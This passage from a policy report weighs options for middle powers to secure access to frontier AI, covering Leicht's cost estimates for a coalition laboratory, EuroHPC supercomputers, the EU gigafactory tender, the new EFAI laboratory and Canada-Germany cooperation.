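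The episode also involved OpenAI, which limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

The direct harm to most users was probably small, because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models still worked. But the order showed that officials could cut allies off within hours, based on unpublished evidence and a legal theory no court had tested. Contracts with Anthropic did not protect foreign companies.

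### A moonshot, if everything else fails

Anton Leicht had been sceptical of plans for an independent frontier model. In the essay he wrote after the order, he still calls deals with the United States the best option, but says that he and other sceptics dismissed the alternative too easily. He argues that a country needs its own system, however much it costs, if the best systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage and no ally can rely on access to American ones. He thinks both conditions increasingly look true.

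Leicht expects a serious attempt to cost about $500 billion over four years, and about $100 billion more for every six months of delay, according to Reed's summary of an interview with him. At that rate, starting a year late would bring the total to $700 billion. The original figure comes to $125 billion a year, about ten times the yearly budget in the European plan and close to the $140 billion that Brookings's five companies each expect to spend, on average, in 2026.

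The estimates differ mostly because Leicht does not count on a scientific breakthrough. He wants the coalition to copy what already works, and he dismisses smaller efforts as "sovereignty theatre". Even rich companies have found this approach difficult. Leicht mentions that xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic and that Meta's laboratory is still struggling. A coalition of governments could continue without making a profit, but voters would have to accept the cost.

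Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members. Europe would bring money and industry but has neither a frontier laboratory nor enough computing power. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they need American security guarantees. Washington could also make separate offers to individual members. Britain, for example, might accept large data centres and an exemption from export controls, leaving the others with a larger bill.

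To prevent this, he suggests that members commit most of the money, staff and infrastructure in advance. That would make leaving expensive but also increase the danger of hold-up, so members would have to agree on guaranteed access before they paid.

The Blueprint assumes that the partners can keep buying advanced chips, which in practice means American ones. The Commerce Department, which cut off Fable, also controls exports of those chips. The partners could not end this dependence soon, however much they spent. Europe ended its dependence on American rockets by building Ariane, but a new chip industry would probably cost more and take longer.

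### Bargaining for access first

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends that governments run less capable models of their own for essential services and contract with several foreign suppliers for the best ones. Most governments could afford this combination, and if one supplier failed, the others might still deliver.

Middle powers can offer AI companies places to build data centres, and could ask for guaranteed use of the companies' models in return. Leicht says in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that the companies may want data centres abroad because of political opposition at home and the risk of keeping all their computers in one country. A host would have to move quickly, since the companies expect a large centre to take 18 to 24 months to build.

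Chatham House gives similar advice. It suggests that countries find one or two specialities that others need and trade them to AI companies for long-term access. It thinks the most coherent choice for many middle powers is to align with the United States or China.

The June order exposed a weakness in such deals. Anthropic could have promised a Norwegian customer access for ten years and put the computers in Norway, but it would still have needed a licence to serve that customer. Norway would have had some leverage, because it could have threatened to cut the power or seize the building. But a government would make such a threat only in a very serious dispute, and the threat could not make the company send the next model.

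The blogger guywj, replying to Leicht in *The Future’s Not Set*, argues that the threat has to come from several countries at once, because each supplier to the chip industry is vulnerable alone. Guywj admits that the Dutch chip-making machines, perhaps the strongest asset any middle power has, gave Europe almost no leverage over American export policy. The United States could respond with pressure over defence, finance or trade.

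Guywj would therefore form the coalition first, use it to bargain for access, and turn it into a laboratory only if bargaining failed. Washington could break up either kind of coalition by tempting members away one at a time, but a failed negotiation would cost much less than a failed laboratory. The disadvantage is delay, since Leicht estimates that two years of unsuccessful bargaining would add $400 billion to the price of the laboratory.

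### Staying a step behind

Another objection to the Blueprint is that its members could save a great deal by not trying to build the best model. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes that middle powers pool money and talent to build an open model one or two steps behind the best. It predicts that AI companies will keep competing hard, so most of the profit will go to hardware makers and firms that use AI. A shared model would help sustain that competition.

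The Blueprint projects that a laboratory training in 2028 at 2027's leading scale would pay $2.8 billion for the run instead of $6.6 billion. The saving could be larger, because chips improve and competitors' methods leak. An openly published model also protects its users against an order like the one in June, since nobody can switch off a copy that a user has already downloaded.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that somebody has to publish such models. They expect governments to stop the release of the most capable ones, which would widen the gap just when it mattered most. They put the present gap at three months in one place and more than six in another. Their argument applies mainly to countries that wait for American or Chinese companies to publish. A laboratory that trains its own second-best model does not need those companies' permission, though it still needs chips.

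Their stronger argument is that a laboratory six months behind could fall further behind every year if the best systems begin to do much of the research for the next ones. If progress is steadier, the laboratory could offer most of the same services six months late. That delay would rarely matter to a hospital or a tax office, but it might matter to a government defending its networks against a newer model.

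### Companies that already build models

A public laboratory could also harm the companies a country hopes to help. The French company Mistral, for example, sells its own models. If a laboratory partly funded by France gave away a better one, Mistral would lose customers, although it would also save the cost of training a model from scratch.

The Blueprint proposes that the partnership train the expensive general model and that companies adapt it and sell applications, much as private firms use public roads. Petropoulos and colleagues propose licensing some models to companies and inviting them to advise the laboratory, while governments keep control. Neither proposal can guarantee that a company would earn more by adapting models than by developing them.

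The companies whose knowledge would help the laboratory most would also risk the most by sharing it. Dassault feared that a competitor would gain its expertise through FCAS, and an AI company would have the same worry if its engineers worked beside those of a foreign rival. The company's government might then insist on a guaranteed share of the work, or refuse to join. Petropoulos and colleagues expect countries to favour their own industries, so they try to limit this by giving members little say over individual projects.

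### Civilian models in military hands

CERN's published findings would need much more work to become a weapon, but a published AI model is ready to use. According to Anthropic, the technique that led to the June order was essentially to ask Fable to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. Programmers make that request every day, and an attacker can use the flaws the model finds to break in.

| Proposal | Who would get the models | Stated position on defence use |
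|---|---|---|
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Everyone at first, then licensed companies, then customers of a controlled service | Security zones for dual-use research. The rules on access and membership do not restrict members' armed forces |
| Brundage | Smaller versions go to the whole world | Civilian purposes only |
| Abecassis and colleagues | The founders decide | No limit. Stronger armed forces are one of the benefits |

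The Blueprint even objects to one family of open models partly because its licence forbids most military use. Leicht's argument for the moonshot also depends on the military advantage AI may give, so a coalition that spent $500 billion for that reason would hardly forbid its own armies to use the result.

Brundage's rule is the clearest, but banning military work inside the laboratory would not stop an army from using the versions of the model that the laboratory distributed. The laboratory could refuse military customers if it kept the weights and ran the service itself. Its staff would then have to decide, for example, whether a defence ministry that wanted to protect its payroll system counted as a military user. They could not enforce any such decision if the model were open, as Silicon Continent proposes.

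This would be especially awkward for neutral countries such as Switzerland, which the European plan lists as a founder. An AI laboratory could let members stay out of a separate military project, as the European Space Agency does, but their contributions would still have paid for the general model that project was built on.

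## Joint public AI projects in Europe and Canada, from EuroHPC to the EFAI laboratory

None of the laboratories in these plans existed by the end of 2026, but European states had been buying supercomputers together since 2018. On 2 December 2026 seven of them announced a research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which would use some of that shared computing power.

### Buying computers together

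The EU and a group of European states buy supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC. The EU pays up to half the cost of the largest machines and up to 35 percent of the cost of medium-sized ones. The host country pays the rest, often with partners. Each side gets computing time in proportion to what it paid.

LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, cost about €200 million. The EU paid half, so half of the computing hours go to projects that EuroHPC selects from across Europe. Finland paid about a quarter, so it controls only about a quarter of the hours even though the computer is on its territory. Its partners in the consortium split the rest according to their contributions. EuroHPC's members can divide the hours this way because they pay mostly in money, whereas the space station's partners have to negotiate what each contribution is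 worth.

Researchers, public bodies and companies can apply for the EU's share of computing time if they are based in the EU or in a country that has joined the relevant EU funding programmes. Researchers use the machines for free, and reviewers choose among their projects on merit. Companies pay for purely commercial work, which may take up no more than a fifth of that share.

Since 2024 the EU has also supported "AI factories", centres built around these supercomputers that help start-ups and researchers train models. There were 19 by the spring of 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. The EU and its members have committed €10 billion to them.

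A country that lost access to LUMI would have no copy of the machine to use instead, so in principle the host could exploit its partners' dependence. But supercomputers go out of date in about six years, so a host that cheated its partners would soon need their money for the next one. EuroHPC signed a contract with Bull for LUMI's successor, LUMI-AI, in August 2026. This was Bull's first major deal since the French government renationalised the company, according to Kelly (2026), in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*. Gibson (2026), in *AMD to power Europe’s next-gen LUMI-AI supercomputer*, reports that the processors will come from the American company AMD, so the partners still depend on American export policy even though they have pooled their purchases.

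### The gigafactories shrink and multiply

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen promised four "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and a €20 billion fund to support them. Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development* (2025) quotes her calling the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI". The comparison is loose, because CERN's members share a machine that no company would build, and the gigafactories will rent out processors much like those that customers can already rent from Microsoft or Amazon.

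Companies and public bodies responded with 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states. When EuroHPC opened the formal tender on 30 July 2026, the planned number of gigafactories had grown to as many as seven. The budget is up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors, according to *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026).

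Most of the sites will be smaller than von der Leyen promised. According to Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*, which cites Politico, four would have 25,000 to 75,000 chips and receive up to €1 billion each in public money. Three larger ones would have 40,000 to 100,000 chips and receive up to €2 billion each. The total would be 220,000 to 600,000 chips, compared with 400,000 in the original plan.

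The lower total is probably more reliable. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that EuroHPC has firm budget commitments only for a first phase, and that a second phase would increase capacity by 2.5 to 3 times. Those multiples match the gap between the lower and upper figures for each type of site, so the upper figures seem to depend on money nobody has yet promised. Of the €5 billion the EU is supposed to pay, only €1 billion is available. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments are still negotiating.

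The public share is also smaller than it sounds, because it covers about a third of the cost of the chips and none of the buildings, electricity or staff. If chips make up 60 percent of a site's cost, the public pays about 20 percent of the total. In Poland's cheaper approach, the government guarantees that it will buy part of the computing power, and private consortia design, finance and run the site, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Europa buduje potęgę AI. Polska chce inwestycji wartej ponad 10 mld zł* (2026). The support is worth a little over 400 million zloty for an investment of more than 10 billion.

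Industry experts told the news site Reporter, which Fakti.bg cites, that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They also object to having to split capacity equally between training and running models, because they put demand at closer to 30 percent for training and 70 percent for use. When the tender opened in July, members of the European Parliament and industry representatives were already questioning the demand, and a Commission official answered that the existing infrastructure was full, Antena 3 reports. The experts and the official could both be right, because researchers who queue for free time on LUMI may not pay for time on a gigafactory.

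Bids were due on 12 November 2026, and the Commission expects to choose the winners early in 2027. Each site should open within 18 months of its contract, so the first may open in the second half of 2028. The Blueprint for a laboratory of middle powers had relied on larger sites being available by 2027.

The EU could build one very large cluster with the money it plans to spread over seven sites. A single site would suit the largest training runs better, because the processors have to exchange data constantly. But every bid needs the support of at least one national government, and at least ten governments are backing bids. Spreading the sites works like fair return, except that countries receive data centres instead of contracts.

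Countries outside the EU have a weaker position. Switzerland helped pay for LUMI and gets computing time on it, but EuroHPC's rules allow only EU members to host its supercomputers. The gigafactory tender also describes sites in one or more member states. An agreement signed in November 2025 brought Switzerland back into the EU programmes that fund research and computing, so its researchers can compete for computing time. Their alternative is the Swiss supercomputer Alps, which has more than 10,000 advanced processors. Swiss universities used it to train Apertus, an open language model they published in 2025.

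### A prize of computing hours

The Commission has also tried giving a large amount of computing time to one project. In February 2026 it launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to build a model with more than 400 billion parameters. In June it chose a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn. Pala (2026) reports in *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* that the model must be openly available and cover all 24 official EU languages.

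The prize is up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's capacity for a year, according to *Sovereign Compute* in the newsletter aicentral. In early 2026, EuroHPC's four largest machines had about 54,000 processors for AI work, of different makes and ages. The full 2.5 percent of those would be about 1,350 processors running all year, or nearly 12 million processor hours.

That much computing time may be enough for a model of this size. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours for the final training of its 671-billion-parameter V3 model, although that figure excludes earlier experiments. But the available time is unlikely to be enough to match the best American models, whose developers can run many more experiments.

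As aicentral points out, the EU has no replacement if EUROPA fails. But the Commission had a reason to choose one winner, because splitting the prize among three teams would have left each with about 450 processors. The members have settled the question of access much as CERN did, by making the results open to everyone. This also means they will have no way to withhold the model from someone who misuses it.

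### Seven states plan a laboratory

EFAI is the closest European governments have come to a "CERN for AI". Its founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with the support of the European Commission. The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), says the laboratory will take on research that is too long-term for private investors and needs more computing power than universities have.

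EFAI's researchers would work on new ways for machines to learn, tools for scientific research, and models of the physical world, which might predict, for example, what happens to a stack of boxes if a robot pulls out the bottom one. The laboratory does not plan to compete directly with the companies that make chatbots. According to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026), von der Leyen said at the same summit in Paris that the United States and China had both restricted access to leading technology over the past year. But EFAI would not give Europe a replacement soon if Washington cut off American models again, as it did in June.

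The project has two parts, which Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* describes:

- The states will form a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal body that EU law provides for shared digital projects. It will pool their computing time with time that the EU provides, and other states may join.
- The consortium will own a non-profit company, which will run the laboratory. The company will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them.

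This keeps governments away from individual research projects, as Petropoulos and colleagues recommended. EU law requires member states to hold a majority of votes in such a consortium, but it leaves most of the voting rules to the founders, who have not published any. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will help choose the laboratory's leaders, its first research topics and the rules for allocating public resources. Its members serve in a personal capacity, so a researcher from ETH Zurich can sit on it even though Switzerland is not a founder.

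#### What the partners would contribute

The founding companies, which include AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, have pledged €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. The European plan for a "CERN for AI" asked for at least €10 billion a year, more than sixty times as much. When CFG, the think tank behind that plan, commented on an earlier proposal for a non-profit European laboratory, it cited an estimate that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models.

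Part of the €800 million will come as computing time and engineering help, but the companies have not said how much. The partners will have to decide what these contributions are worth, as ITER's members did with magnets. Suppose AMD supplies processors that sell for €100 million and cost it €50 million to make. If the laboratory credits them at the selling price, AMD fulfils €100 million of its pledge by spending €50 million. AMD may also gain if researchers write software that works well on its processors, since many AI developers now write mainly for processors from Nvidia, its larger competitor.

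The states may add 100 million hours of processor time a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. The French announcement says they are "planning" to provide this support, while Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* says they are still analysing whether they can.

| Computing power | Processors |
|---|---|
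| EUROPA's prize, estimated | About 1,350 |
| EFAI, if the states provide the hours | About 11,400 |
| Mistral's new data centre near Paris | 13,800 |
| One of the smaller planned gigafactories | 25,000 to 75,000 |
| One of the larger planned gigafactories | 40,000 to 100,000 |
| xAI's first large data centre in Memphis, in 2025 | About 200,000 |

The table is only a rough guide, because a new processor can do several times the work of an old one. EFAI would have about a ninth as many processors as the largest gigafactory and a seventeenth as many as the American site, and American companies have built larger sites since. It would have somewhat fewer than the French company Mistral plans to have in one building.

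The laboratory could concentrate its 100 million hours by taking over all of JUPITER, EuroHPC's largest machine, which has about 24,000 processors, for nearly six months of the year. But JUPITER already has other users, and those hours are about a fifth of what EuroHPC's four largest machines can provide in a year, so the states will have to buy more machines or give other researchers less time. They are better placed to do this than most, since LUMI, JUPITER and Italy's Leonardo are all in founding countries, and France expects its own large machine, Alice Recoque, in 2027. If they offer the hours in small amounts at many sites, EFAI will be able to run many modest experiments but no very large one.

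The hours could be worth more than the companies' pledge. At a rental price of €2 an hour, they would cost €200 million a year, or €1 billion over five years. According to the announcement, the first stage of the project is worth "more than 1bn EUR" in total, which suggests that the founders have valued the hours at a low price or have not yet counted all of them.

#### What the founders have not settled

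The founders of the EFAI laboratory have not chosen a director or said how many computing hours each state will provide, or where. The hardest open question is who may use the results, because the founders want both open science and new European companies. If the laboratory immediately publishes a much cheaper way to train models, American companies may profit first because they have far more processors. But other laboratories, including those in countries that paid for the work, cannot learn from the method if it is reserved for a European start-up.

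Patent licences like ITER's could be a compromise, but they would not cover trade secrets, which the Blueprint considers more important than patents in AI. The founders also have to decide whether to publish the laboratory's model weights.

EFAI's organisers expect to name more contributors and begin work in the second quarter of 2027. Before then, each state has to approve its membership under its national procedures, and the Commission has to approve the consortium, a step it has promised to speed up.

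Until EFAI opens, the EU's research programme is supporting RAISE, a smaller project to connect existing laboratories. The Commission launched it in November 2025 as a "virtual institute" with €107 million, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. Because its researchers stay where they are, governments do not have to compete to host it, but it also does little to gather enough people and processors in one place.

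### Civilian money and military users

The EU has traditionally kept its research programmes out of defence. Its main programme, Horizon Europe, may fund only projects with a civilian purpose, and a separate European Defence Fund pays for military research. EuroHPC receives part of its money from Horizon Europe, and its calls for research proposals have usually asked for a civilian purpose too.

This separation weakened in 2025. In April the Commission proposed letting the part of Horizon Europe that invests in start-ups support dual-use companies, and Parliament and the member governments agreed on an exception late that year. In July the Commission proposed opening Horizon Europe's successor programme, which starts in 2028, to dual-use research more generally. Many universities had opposed such a change when the Commission consulted them in 2024. Like the critics at German laboratories,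 they feared secrecy and the loss of foreign partners.

Newer AI projects openly include defence. Nineteen EU states have signed a manifesto for a joint industrial AI project coordinated by Germany. The project's sectors include defence, farming and health care, according to Key4biz's *AI, 19 Paesi UE al lavoro su una nuova infrastruttura federata*. In November 2026 the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, named defence and space as one of six priority areas, according to Європейська правда's *У ЄС презентували план впровадження ШІ у шість сфер економіки* (2026). He has also proposed a privately funded centre to design chips for robots, cars, aircraft and defence, as TechCentral.ie's *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap* reports. The European Space Agency turned to defence in 2025 as part of the same shift.

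The gigafactories will probably have military customers unless someone forbids it, because the private consortia running them will need to fill their capacity. Press reports on the tender mention no ban. Libnanews' detailed account of EFAI does not mention defence. The founders may have thought the question premature or preferred to avoid an argument before the launch.

The question of military use will be hard to avoid for long, because a model that predicts how objects move would help both a warehouse robot and an armed drone. A rule against military work could not stop armies from using a published model, but it would determine whether defence ministries could pay for research at the laboratory and whether some results had to stay secret. Computing time is easier to restrict than a published model, because a supercomputer's managers can check who is asking for it and refuse.

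### Canada and Germany leave the models to companies

Canada takes part in some EU research programmes, but for AI it has also made a looser arrangement with Germany. The two governments announced a digital alliance in December 2025 and followed it with a declaration on AI in February 2026, promising to cooperate on research, skilled staff and secure computing. Both documents are statements of intent and did not create a common budget, a jointly owned machine or a body in which the two countries vote. Either government can therefore stop cooperating without breaking a treaty.

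Companies own the models. In December 2024 Canada promised its leading developer, Cohere, up to C$240 million to help it buy computing power, but the funding gave the public no right to the model weights. In April 2026 Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, a German company that had presented itself as a European alternative to American suppliers. aicentral reports that the sale raised doubts about whether Aleph Alpha's promises on European sovereignty would last under a foreign owner.

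This replaces one foreign dependence with another for Germany, though probably a milder one. Canada has less reason than the United States to cut off an ally, and Cohere lets customers run its models on their own servers. A German ministry with a copy of a model could keep using it if relations with Canada worsened. But the ministry would have no right to the next version, and no vote on what Cohere builds or whether the company is sold again.

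EFAI would give Germany a vote of this kind, but EFAI does not yet have a model. Schwarz Digits has an interest in both approaches, because its parent company invested in Aleph Alpha before the sale and it is now a founding partner of EFAI. The founders will need to settle how much influence a company gets for its pledge before the laboratory produces any model that could compete with Cohere's.
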